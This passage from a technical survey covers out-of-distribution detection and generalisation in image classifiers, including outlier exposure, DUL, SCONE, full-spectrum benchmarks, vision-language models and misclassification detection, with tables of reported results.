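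None of these guarantees would help with the sensor fault. The detector that uses the gap accepts a faulty A at a reading of 1, because healthy sensors often produce such readings.

### Why generalisation needs an assumption about the shifts

The training data from healthy sensors show that most objects with a reading of 1 are Bs, but not whether a future fault will add 3 to the readings or subtract 3. The best cut-off is 3 if the fault adds and −3 if it subtracts. The compromise cut-off of 1.5 works only for a developer who knows that faults add. If the family includes faults in both directions, no single cut-off has a worst-case accuracy above 57.9%, which the original classifier already achieves.

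Assuming strict covariate shift avoids this problem, because what the training data show about a reading of 1 then remains true. But if the shifted inputs fall where there were no training examples, the developer also needs a reason to believe that the pattern continues there.

More varied data can replace part of the assumption. Suppose the sensor also measures an empty tray before each object, and this tray reading is 0 on a healthy sensor and 3 on a faulty one. If we subtract the tray reading from the object's reading, the best cut-off for the result is 0 on both kinds of sensor. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features of this sort, and it could find this one if the training data came from both kinds of sensor. If all the training data came from healthy sensors, the tray reading would always be 0, so subtracting it would not improve the fit to the data.

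## Experiments on spotting new classes and classifying shifted inputs

A deployed classifier should label the snowy cat "cat" and reject the aeroplane. Trying to improve rejection can interfere with labelling in two ways. Training a network to recognise outliers may make it label shifted inputs less accurately. A detector may also reject shifted inputs that the network labels correctly.

### How outlier exposure works

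Outlier exposure requires a supply of images from outside the known classes. These images need no labels, so a developer can collect them from the web or borrow them from another dataset. At each training step the network receives a batch of labelled ID images and a batch of outliers, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{out}}, \qquad L_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

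The first term is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, on the ID images. For each image, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The second term applies to the outliers and is lowest when the network gives all $K$ classes the same probability. With ten classes, its minimum is $\log 10$, or about 2.30. If the network gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%, the second term is about 4.15. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. After training, the detector uses MSP as its score.

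The loss includes no shifted inputs, but it can still change the network's predictions on them because the network processes every image with the same weights. Suppose the outliers lack the fur texture of the training cats. The network can lower its outlier loss by predicting flatter probabilities whenever that texture is missing. Falling snow also hides the texture, so the network predicts flatter probabilities for the snowy cat too.

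A flatter prediction can still be correct. If the probability of "cat" falls from 90% to 30% and no other class exceeds 20%, the predicted label is still "cat". But a narrow lead is easier to lose, so we expect some labels to change.

### A lower bound on the loss

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, turn this intuition into a theorem about detectors that use MSP. Let $P_{\text{shift}}$ be the distribution of shifted inputs and $P_{\text{new}}$ that of new-class inputs. Then

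$$\text{loss on } P_{\text{shift}} \;\geq\; C - \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{new}}}\!\left[\sqrt{2\,(L_{\text{out}} - \log K)}\right] - 2\,d(P_{\text{shift}}, P_{\text{new}})$$

The loss on the left is the average cross-entropy, and $C$ does not depend on the classifier. As predictions on new-class inputs approach equal probabilities, the middle term shrinks to zero and the lower bound on the left-hand side rises.

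The last term, the disparity discrepancy $d$, is based on how much two classifiers' predicted probabilities differ on average. It is the largest amount by which this average difference on shifted inputs can exceed the average difference on new-class inputs, over all pairs of classifiers that the chosen type of network can represent.

The theorem requires $d$ to be small. Suppose a network gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes on new-class inputs. It then nearly agrees with a trivial classifier that always outputs equal probabilities on those inputs. If $d$ is small, the two must also nearly agree on shifted inputs, so the network gives nearly equal probabilities there too.

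Zhang and colleagues consider a small $d$ realistic because new-class inputs are very diverse and some closely resemble known classes. But $d$ compares averages over all the inputs, and a flexible network can make it large. If a network can tell noisy animals from house numbers, it can represent two classifiers that agree on the house numbers and disagree on the animals, which puts $d$ close to its maximum of 1. With ten classes and unambiguous labels, $C$ is 0.8 in the proof if the network can represent the trivial classifier. The bound is then zero or negative whenever $d$ is at least 0.4.

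The theorem also bounds the loss, not the accuracy. A network that gave the correct class a probability of 45% on every shifted image, and split the rest evenly among the other nine classes, would have a loss of 0.8 but make no mistakes. The theorem therefore describes how the damage could arise, and we need experiments to see whether accuracy falls.

Detectors that use the energy score need a separate argument because fine-tuning for them does not explicitly require equal probabilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that when training raises the energy of an outlier, it lowers each logit in proportion to its softmax probability. The largest logit therefore falls fastest, which evens out the probabilities.

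### What happened to accuracy under noise

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their accuracy on test images with added Gaussian noise. They took their outliers from ImageNet-RC, a version of ImageNet with smaller images, and averaged FPR95 over six other collections, including house numbers, textures and scenes. Entropy regularisation is their name for outlier exposure with the loss above. POEM is an energy-based method that selects the most informative outliers for training. DUL is the method Zhang and colleagues propose.

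| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier with MSP | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| Entropy regularisation | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 96.10% | 79.03% | 3.61% |
| POEM | 94.32% | 78.89% | 3.32% |
| DUL | 96.02% | 88.01% | 5.89% |

Entropy regularisation lowered FPR95 by 35 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on noisy images by almost 15 points. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the drop.

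The choice of outliers may explain part of the loss. According to Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet-RC contains all thousand ImageNet classes, including many breeds of dog, and "dog" is also a CIFAR-10 class. The network therefore learned to be unsure about some images that it should have labelled confidently. They repeated the experiment with TIN-597, a set of outliers from *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) built by removing ImageNet classes related to CIFAR. Accuracy on noisy images was then 80.51% with entropy regularisation, 83.67% with energy fine-tuning and 83.17% with POEM. The losses fell from 8 to 15 points to about 4 to 7, but detection was worse, with an FPR95 of 24.34% for POEM.

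The same change of outliers suggests that flatter predictions may not fully explain the loss of accuracy. Energy fine-tuning with ImageNet-RC raised the average entropy of the network's predictions on shifted images from 0.11 to 1.05, where 2.30 would mean equal probabilities for all classes. With TIN-597, the entropy rose only to 0.14, but accuracy on noisy images still fell by almost 4 points.

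The damage also depended on the kind of shift. Averaged over fifteen types of corruption, the error rate was 23.6% for the plain classifier and 32.4% after entropy regularisation with ImageNet-RC. The error rate rose from 42.4% to 82.0% on images altered to look as if seen through frosted glass, but fell from 18.2% to 17.0% on images with altered contrast. The network may have learned to be unsure about features that the outliers share with some corruptions but not others, although the error rates alone can't confirm this.

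### How much outlier training is too much

Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight $\lambda$. The plain network's error rate on noisy images is 9.55% in this experiment but 12.65% in the main one, so the figures below are comparable only with each other.

| Method | Weight | Error rate, noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy regularisation | 0 | 9.55% | 35.15% |
| | 0.0005 | 13.58% | 8.36% |
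| | 0.005 | 15.48% | 6.37% |
| | 0.05 | 17.97% | 5.71% |
| | 0.5 | 18.53% | 5.60% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0 | 9.55% | 20.57% |
| | 0.0001 | 9.46% | 14.69% |
| | 0.001 | 10.32% | 13.54% |
| | 0.01 | 16.43% | 8.15% |
| | 0.1 | 24.38% | 6.11% |

Putting more weight on the outliers generally improved detection and increased errors, but not at the same rate. With entropy regularisation, the smallest weight lowered FPR95 by almost 27 points and raised the error rate by 4 points. A weight a thousand times larger lowered FPR95 by less than 3 more points and raised the error rate by another 5. With energy fine-tuning, the smallest weight improved detection by 6 points without reducing accuracy. A developer who uses outliers could avoid much of the increase in errors by checking accuracy on shifted images while choosing the weight.

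The loss of accuracy nearly disappeared with larger images and more classes. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-200, which has 200 of the ImageNet classes, and used the other 800 as outliers. Accuracy under noise was 74.84% for the plain classifier, 74.75% with entropy regularisation and 73.31% with energy fine-tuning.

Most of the benefit disappeared too. Entropy regularisation lowered FPR95 from 58.23% to 53.62%, but the energy score on the plain network gave 51.94% without training on outliers. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, likewise found that outlier exposure was the best method on small benchmarks but struggled on large ones. They attribute much of its success on small benchmarks to overlap between the training and test outliers, measured by the distance between their features. They found it hard to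 collect outliers that cover the possible shifts for a dataset as varied as ImageNet. The ImageNet-200 result is therefore weak evidence that outlier training becomes harmless at scale, since the training may have had little effect of any kind.

### Keeping unfamiliarity out of the class probabilities

Entropy regularisation uses the class probabilities both to choose the label and to judge whether the input is unfamiliar. DUL (decoupled uncertainty learning) uses a separate quantity for the second purpose.

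In DUL the network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class. The probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k / \alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the $\alpha$s. The $\alpha$s also define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its spread measures how uncertain those probabilities are. For example, outputs of 90 for "cat" and 10 for "dog" give "cat" a probability of 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Outputs of 9 and 1 give the same probability, but the standard deviation is about 9 points.

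This spread represents distributional uncertainty, which arises when an input differs from the training data. Data uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself, as with the dog-like cat. The uncertainty of the final class probabilities reflects both.

Fine-tuning with DUL increases the spread on outliers by a set margin and penalises any change in their class probabilities. The detector uses the spread as its score. The label is the class with the highest probability, so the network can mark an input as unfamiliar without changing its label.

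DUL kept the plain classifier's accuracy under noise and cut FPR95 from 41.96% to 5.89%. Its detection was still worse than that of POEM and energy fine-tuning, which both had an FPR95 below 4%. On CIFAR-100 with the same outliers, DUL had 56.27% accuracy and 12.49% FPR95, compared with 42.18% and 9.89% for POEM.

Zhang and colleagues also added DUL's penalty on changed class probabilities to the two older methods, which helps to show where the conflict comes from. The penalty raised energy fine-tuning's accuracy on noisy images from 79.03% to 87.45%, while its FPR95 rose only from 3.61% to 6.17%. Entropy regularisation's accuracy also recovered, to 87.41%, but its FPR95 rose from 6.63% to 29.56%. The energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, so it can still change when the class probabilities are fixed. Entropy regularisation marks outliers by flattening the same probabilities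 that the penalty holds in place.

DUL is close to energy fine-tuning with this penalty. In the ImageNet version, Zhang and colleagues set negative logits to zero, take $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, and measure distributional uncertainty by $\alpha_0$. The logarithm of $\alpha_0$ is then the energy score of the adjusted logits.

### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

DUL uses no shifted images in training. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, start from the observation that a deployed system receives them for free, mixed with everything else. They model this unlabelled "wild" data as

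$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1 - \pi_{\text{shift}} - \pi_{\text{new}}) \, P_{\text{in}} + \pi_{\text{shift}} \, P_{\text{shift}} + \pi_{\text{new}} \, P_{\text{new}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{shift}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the shares of shifted and new-class inputs. The developer does not know which input is of which kind.

WOODS, an earlier method by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, trains on wild data that contain only ID and new-class inputs. It gives positive energy, which marks an input as outside, to as many wild inputs as possible (in this notation, lower energy means more familiar). It must also keep the classification loss low and let at most about 5% of the labelled ID inputs fall outside. If the wild data also contain shifted inputs, WOODS pushes those outside too and flattens their class probabilities.

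Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, adds a margin by requiring most ID inputs to have energy below a negative number $\eta$, rather than below zero. This pulls the ID inputs further inside the boundary, along with shifted inputs if they have similar features.

They prove a version of this claim for two classes. Suppose every shifted input lies within a distance $\delta$ of an ID input of the same class, measured between features, and the gap between the two logits changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the network classifies all ID inputs correctly and meets the margin on all of them, it also classifies every shifted input correctly when

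$$\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} L \delta$$

The proof sets the two logits to equal and opposite values, so the energy never exceeds $-\log 2$. Since no input in this simplified model can have positive energy, the detector would accept every input, including those from new classes. The result supports the claim about classification but cannot show that detection works at the same time.

Bai and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and simulated wild data in which half the images were noisy CIFAR-10 images and a tenth showed house numbers.

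| Training | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95, house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier with energy score | 75.05% | 35.59% |
| WOODS (no margin) | 52.76% | 2.11% |
| SCONE, $\eta = -2$ | 58.47% | 3.19% |
| SCONE, $\eta = -10$ | 84.69% | 10.86% |
| SCONE, $\eta = -20$ | 84.57% | 19.04% |

With a margin of −10, SCONE beat the plain classifier at both tasks. It was 32 percentage points more accurate than WOODS but accepted about five times as many images of house numbers. A larger margin made detection worse and did not improve accuracy further. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SCONE was again more accurate than WOODS but worse at detection. It classified 65.34% of noisy images correctly, against 44.46% for WOODS, and its FPR95 was 27.13%, against 10.50%.

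When outlier exposure treated the wild data as outliers, its accuracy on noisy images was 37.61%, even lower than that of WOODS. This figure is not comparable with the 72.57% from Zhang and colleagues, because the wild data included noisy CIFAR-10 images, so outlier exposure trained the network to make low-confidence predictions on them. The outliers used by Zhang and colleagues contained no such images.

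Bai and colleagues also varied the share of shifted images in the wild data. When there were none, WOODS had an accuracy of 76.44% on noisy images and an FPR95 of 1.18%, so training on house numbers as outliers greatly improved detection without reducing accuracy. When a fifth of the wild data was shifted, accuracy fell to 65.55%. The result without shifted images fits the condition in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, because house numbers look very different from noisy animals and vehicles, and $d$ is probably large.

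SCONE's high accuracy on noisy images depends on having similar noisy images in the wild data, which makes the task closer to domain adaptation than to generalising to an unknown shift. When Zhang and colleagues compared SCONE with DUL, they trained SCONE without shifted images, and it reached only 78.80% accuracy on noisy images, with an FPR95 of 7.02%. Because SCONE lacked its main source of information, the comparison provides little evidence about which method is better for a developer who has wild data.

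### When the detector rejects shifted inputs

The accuracy figures so far include every shifted image, even those that the detector would reject. On CIFAR-10 images, DUL's average distributional uncertainty rose from −21.2 without noise to −14.6 with the strongest noise tested. (The scale is logarithmic, so values can be negative.) A threshold on this score could therefore reject many noisy images that the network labels correctly.

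Full-spectrum evaluation tests for this problem by adding shifted images to the ID images that a detector should accept. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the shifted images for ImageNet are photographs with corruptions such as blur and noise, images in different styles, and a second set of photographs collected after the original set. The new-class images are the same as in the standard test, so the two results can be compared directly. *OpenOOD v1.5* covers about 40 methods and reports that the full-spectrum test is a significant challenge for all current approaches.

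Many test collections of new classes also differ from ImageNet in appearance, because other people gathered the images differently. A detector can do well on them by reacting to the appearance. To separate the effect of new classes from that of appearance, *ImageNet-OOD* takes its new-class images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the thousand ImageNet classes come. It leaves out classes that contain a known class or are contained in one, such as "frozen dessert", which overlaps with "ice cream". It also leaves out all living things, because their category labels are inconsistent. Checking the classes and images by hand took about 26 hours. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

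The following AUROC figures are averages over 13 networks trained on ImageNet. ViM combines features and logits. In the last three columns, the detector should accept the first group and reject the images from ImageNet-OOD.

| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Corrupted images against ImageNet-OOD | Other styles against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% |
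| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% |

ViM beat MSP by more than 4 points on OpenImage-O, a collection of new-class images from a different source. The advantage disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the eight other scores in the study beat MSP by as much as one point. Much of the apparent progress in detecting new classes may therefore have come from detecting a different source of images.

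All three scores do worse than chance in the last column. A photograph of a new class usually scores as more familiar than a drawing or sculpture of a known one. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so if half the images to accept were ordinary photographs and half were in other styles, MSP would have an AUROC of about 64%, energy 59% and ViM 58%.

The researchers considered whether the images in other styles were simply further from ImageNet than the images of new classes. They used a separate network, trained on other data, to measure each image's distance to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet, and compared groups of images at similar distances. Energy, ViM and a third recent score, ReAct, still detected the change of style more readily than the new classes.

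In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the network's label correct and lowered its confidence only from about 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, all the scores ranked the photograph above 99% of the new-class images. Afterwards, MSP still ranked it above 95% of them, but energy ranked it above 84% and ViM above only 62%.

They also applied the detectors to networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the detectors should not rate any image as more familiar than another. But they marked blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, while their performance on images from ImageNet-OOD was close to chance. Some of the detectors' reaction to appearance must therefore come from the structure of the network and the score rather than from anything the network learned about its classes.

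A detector's result on new-class detection can also improve because it scores ID images differently. On ImageNet-OOD, using the largest logit as the score beat MSP by 0.7 points, although the two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically. The gain came from ranking misclassified ID images higher, which is an improvement only if the detector is meant to accept those images.

### Do better classifiers detect new classes better?

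There is evidence that a good classifier can also be a good detector, as the title of a 2021 paper by Vaze and colleagues suggests: *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* Open-set recognition means classifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones, and a good closed-set classifier is one with high accuracy on the known classes. The results on outlier training, by contrast, might suggest that a developer has to choose between a good classifier and a good detector.

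Results in *OpenOOD v1.5* allow a check on this idea. The paper compares seven networks trained on ImageNet-200 with different kinds of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Their accuracy on ID images ranged from 83.4% to 87.3%. With MSP as the score, the correlation between this accuracy and AUROC on the harder new-class images works out at 0.95. For the corresponding seven networks trained on all of ImageNet, it is 0.87.

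The link depends on the score. With ASH, which removes a large share of the network's internal activations before scoring, the correlation on ImageNet-200 is only 0.22. The most accurate network had the highest AUROC with MSP (84.1%) but the lowest with ASH (79.4%). Seven networks are also too few to establish a general rule.

Wang and colleagues also report a strong correlation, but between two kinds of detection benchmark. Methods that do well on tests labelled "OOD detection" also tend to do well on tests labelled "open-set recognition". Their results still suggest one reason why classification and detection might improve together. The energy score and the largest logit performed best overall, and both depend on the magnitude of a network's features, which was larger for known classes than for unknown ones. Training that strengthens the features of known classes could therefore help with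 both classification and detection.

This evidence is compatible with the trade-off found by Zhang and colleagues. The correlation compares networks trained without outliers, whereas the trade-off appears when a developer fine-tunes a network to give uncertain predictions on outliers. The correlation also involves closed-set accuracy, while the trade-off involves accuracy under noise. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, entropy regularisation left accuracy on clean images at 96%, so closed-set accuracy could not have predicted that detection would improve or that accuracy under noise would fall.

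Some training methods improve both classification and detection. AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each image, raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 77.6%. With ASH as the detection score, it also raised AUROC on the harder new classes from 78.2% to 82.2%. Researchers already use augmentation to improve accuracy on shifted images, and OpenOOD v1.5 reports that it also helps detection in both the standard and the full-spectrum test. The trade-off therefore depends on the training method. Wang and colleagues still see a tension between being robust to a shift and detecting it, and they propose a measure, Outlier-Aware Accuracy, that accounts for both.

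### What "in-distribution" means for vision-language models

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which images the network had trained on. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from very large collections of images and text. To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat". The model converts the image and each description into lists of numbers, then picks the description whose list is closest to the image's.

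Most work on detection with these models defines ID by the developer's list of classes. If the list contains only "cat" and "dog", an aeroplane is a new-class input, even though the model has almost certainly learned from pictures of aeroplanes. If the developer adds a description of an aeroplane to the list, aeroplanes become ID inputs without retraining. Under this definition, the density $p_{\text{in}}$ describes the inputs that belong to the developer's task rather than the model's training data.

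A model with such broad knowledge can help detect images of classes that are not on the list. In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) study detectors that compare an image with descriptions of both known and outside classes. They find that these detectors outperform established methods that use images alone, and attribute this to the model's knowledge of what new classes mean. They also report critical vulnerabilities. The outside descriptions provide information about $p_{\text{out}}$, much as training outliers do. But the model's weights stay the same, so this kind of detection avoids a problem with outlier training, which can make labels on shifted images less accurate.

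Developers often fine-tune vision-language models for a particular task, which reintroduces the trade-off. *ΔEnergy* (2025) proposes a score based on how much an image's energy changes when its similarity to the best-matching description is reduced to a low value. The change is larger for images of known classes. The paper also derives a fine-tuning method from the score and reports that the method improves both OOD detection and OOD generalisation. The reported AUROC, which measures only detection, is 10% to 25% higher than for recent alternatives.

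*OODBench* (2026) argues that a list of classes cannot define what counts as OOD for models trained on such broad data, and that the definition should depend on what a particular model has learned. The makers of most leading models do not allow access to the training distribution, so the paper defines OOD inputs by how well the model connects the image with its meaning. The same photograph of a cat could then be in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for another.

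The missing training data are also a problem for OOD generalisation. A drawing of a dog is a shifted input for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs. But a model trained on web data may have learned from thousands of such drawings, in which case its high accuracy on them is ordinary ID accuracy. Without access to the training data, a researcher cannot tell whether the test measured OOD generalisation or ID accuracy.

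## Experiments on spotting new classes and finding the classifier's own errors

A method can get better at spotting aeroplanes and worse at finding the classifier's own mistakes, because the two kinds of detection require opposite decisions on the dog-like cat. Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happens with commonly used methods.

### OOD detectors tested on errors

The experiments used three image networks (ResNet110, WRN-28-10 and DenseNet) trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. They measured how well various scores separate the networks' right answers from their wrong ones on ordinary test images.

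Six of the methods come from OOD detection. Outlier exposure and LogitNorm change the training, LogitNorm by holding the overall size of the logits fixed. The other four (ODIN, the energy score, the largest logit and ReAct) compute a new score from a network already trained in the ordinary way. ReAct first caps unusually large activations inside the network.

Four more are calibration methods, which aim to make a network's confidence match its accuracy. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently, and the $L_p$ penalty discourages large logits.

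The table gives the results for ResNet110, with AURC in thousandths.

| Method | Aim | AURC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AURC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | Baseline | 9.52 | 90.13% | 89.05 | 84.91% |
| Outlier exposure | OOD detection | 10.10 | 90.02% | 103.06 | 83.81% |
| LogitNorm | OOD detection | 12.57 | 88.82% | 118.00 | 79.56% |
| Largest logit | OOD detection | 14.93 | 85.00% | 125.38 | 77.73% |
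| Energy | OOD detection | 15.13 | 84.72% | 128.66 | 76.80% |
| ReAct | OOD detection | 17.67 | 79.86% | 128.02 | 74.87% |
| ODIN | OOD detection | 20.82 | 79.45% | 167.53 | 68.95% |
| Focal loss | Calibration | 9.89 | 90.66% | 89.70 | 84.63% |
| $L_p$ penalty | Calibration | 13.13 | 88.15% | 122.37 | 82.08% |
| Mixup | Calibration | 16.27 | 86.21% | 87.39 | 84.60% |
| Label smoothing | Calibration | 25.89 | 81.41% | 110.60 | 82.40% |

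On CIFAR-10, the energy score raised the average selective risk from 0.95% to 1.51%, and ODIN raised it to 2.08%. Neither score changes the network's labels, so the increase comes entirely from a worse ranking.

The OOD methods did improve OOD detection. On CIFAR-100, LogitNorm raised ResNet110's AUROC for new classes from 74.21% to 82.50%, averaged over six outside datasets, but lowered its AUROC for errors by more than 5 points. ODIN raised AUROC by about 2 points for new classes but lowered it by 16 for errors.

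Of the six OOD methods, outlier exposure had the highest AUROC for detecting the classifier's errors, with all three networks on both datasets. This fits the result of Bitterwolf and colleagues that the ideal MSP under outlier exposure still contains the top posterior, the quantity that matters for finding errors.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the calibration methods, reports the spread between runs. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, AUROC for errors was 90.76% ± 0.60 for the baseline and 90.70% ± 0.69 for focal loss, a difference much smaller than the spread. Label smoothing lowered it to 81.89% ± 1.64. In ConvMixer, a more recent type of network, label smoothing lowered AUROC from 92.02% to 86.01%. The 2024 paper found the same general pattern in two networks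 trained on ImageNet.

Whether mixup helps detect errors also depends on the measure. FPR95 is here the share of wrong answers that the system accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of right ones. On CIFAR-10, mixup slightly improved FPR95 with all three networks (from 43.33% to 40.71% for ResNet110), although it lowered AUROC. A developer who uses that threshold might still prefer mixup.

Improving misclassification detection can also make a network worse at detecting new classes. CRL is a method for misclassification detection that trains a network to rank its training images by how often it has classified them correctly so far. On CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC for errors and lowered AUROC for new classes with all three networks. With ResNet110, AUROC rose from 84.91% to 86.63% for errors and fell from 74.21% to 72.72% for new classes. On CIFAR-10, however, CRL improved both.

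### Why the errors become harder to find

Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to the difference between the two ideal rules, since the rule for finding errors uses the top posterior and the rule for finding new classes uses the density ratio. Suppose a sharp photograph of the dog-like cat has logits of 8.0 for "cat" and 8.2 for "dog", and a faint photograph of an ordinary cat has logits of 5 and 1. Their energy-based scores are 8.8 and 5.0, which wrongly ranks the ambiguous picture as safer. Their MSPs are 0.55 and 0.98, which correctly ranks it as more likely to be an error. The energy score mostly reflects the size of the largest logit, but an error is likely when the two largest logits are close.

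By contrast, Zhu and colleagues find that methods that change the training lower the network's confidence in its correct answers, so the scores of correct answers overlap more with those of errors. Lower confidence does harm when it changes the order of the scores. For example, if label smoothing sets a target of 95% for every training image, training no longer encourages the network to give a clear cat 99.9% and an odd-looking one 95%. Both end up near 95%, along with any confident mistakes.

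Training to recognise outliers can also erase these differences. To separate cats and dogs from everything else, a network only has to score all cats and dogs higher than the outliers. It can do this while giving the clear cat and the dog-like cat nearly the same score, which makes the error on the dog-like cat hard to find.

### Calibration and ranking

It may seem odd that calibration doesn't help to find errors. A network is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute

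$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{average confidence}(B_m) \big|$$

where $B_m$ is one bin and $n$ is the number of answers.

A classifier that gives every input 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero. But any threshold accepts either all its answers or none, so its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 50%. A second classifier with the same accuracy gives 60% confidence to all its right answers and 59% to all its wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values accepts every right answer and rejects every error.

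Zhu and colleagues describe the difference with a standard decomposition of the expected log-loss, the cross-entropy used in training:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

Calibration loss measures the gap between confidence and the frequency of correct answers. Grouping loss arises when inputs with different chances of a correct answer receive the same score. Irreducible loss comes from ambiguity in the inputs.

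Suppose the first classifier sorts pictures into two classes. It is always right on the clear pictures, which make up 80% of them, and right half the time on the rest. Its calibration loss is 0, its grouping loss is 0.19 and the irreducible loss is 0.14. If it instead gave 100% confidence to the clear pictures and 50% to the others, it would still be calibrated, and its grouping loss would fall to 0. A threshold between these two values would reject every error, along with an equal number of right answers. ECE is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish this useful score from the original, useless one.

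Focal loss had much the same effect on real networks. On CIFAR-100, it cut ResNet110's ECE from 14.98% to 5.66% and DenseNet's from 8.00% to 1.35%. AUROC for detecting errors fell by only 0.3 and 0.1 points, respectively.

Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfident networks, divides all the logits by one number, the temperature. With two classes, this cannot change how inputs rank by MSP, because every gap between the logits shrinks by the same factor. With more classes, the ranking can change a little. Even when Zhu and colleagues chose the temperature on the test set, AUROC for errors rose only from 90.76% to 90.88% for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10. Choosing it on separate validation data lowered AUROC to 89.15%.

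### Training towards flat minima

Zhu and colleagues' own remedy steers training towards flat minima. A minimum is a setting of the network's weights where the loss is low, and it is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, rather than raising it a lot as they do at a sharp minimum. If a correct answer stays the same when the weights change slightly, its class probably scores well above the others. Zhu and colleagues therefore expected flat minima to produce a larger gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

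They combine two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights $\theta$ a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then applies it to the original weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L\!\left(\theta + \rho \, \frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from several points late in training. The combination is called FMFP.

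With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, FMFP lowered AURC from 9.52 to 5.33 thousandths and raised AUROC for detecting errors from 90.13% to 94.07%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gain came from better ranking of predictions by confidence. ECE also fell, from 3.83% to 0.45%, so calibration and ranking can improve together. SAM alone detected errors slightly better than FMFP in this setting, but FMFP had the lower AURC in the other five pairings of network and dataset.

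FMFP also removed a side effect of long training. Late in ordinary training, ResNet110's accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising while its AUROC for detecting errors fell, so stopping early would preserve the higher AUROC but lose accuracy. With flat minima, AUROC improved until the end. FMFP also helped on shifted inputs, raising the average AUROC for detecting errors from 79.92% to 85.20% over fifteen types of image corruption.

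With MSP as the score, FMFP also raised AUROC for detecting new classes by 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-10 with all three networks. The results on CIFAR-100 are less uniform. Each cell below gives AUROC with ordinary training, then with FMFP.

| Network | Errors, MSP | New classes, MSP | New classes, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 84.91% → 87.38% | 74.21% → 72.92% | 76.43% → 80.22% |
| WRN-28-10 | 88.50% → 89.91% | 77.96% → 81.54% | 79.89% → 88.46% |
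| DenseNet | 86.20% → 87.82% | 76.79% → 71.30% | 80.87% → 79.81% |

Error detection improved every time, but new-class detection with MSP got worse in two of the three networks. The energy score gave better results for new classes, though they still fell by a point with DenseNet. A system that uses the energy score for new classes still needs MSP for errors, so it needs two scores or a way to combine them.

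Zhu and colleagues support their method with a bound on the network's expected error. The bound shrinks as the minimum becomes flatter, and they argue that a flatter minimum brings the network closer to the ideal classifier and so improves both kinds of rejection. The bound covers only inputs from the training distribution, so it can help explain the results on errors but gives no guarantee for new classes, where the experimental results are mixed.

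### A different use for outliers

*OpenMix* (2023) uses outliers to find the classifier's errors on known classes. Outlier exposure trains on whole outliers, whereas OpenMix blends an outlier with an ID image and blends their labels in the same proportions. For example, a picture that is 70% cat and 30% outlier has a target of 70% for "cat" and 30% for an extra class meaning "none of these". Unlike outlier exposure, this teaches the network intermediate levels of confidence for pictures that only partly resemble a known class.

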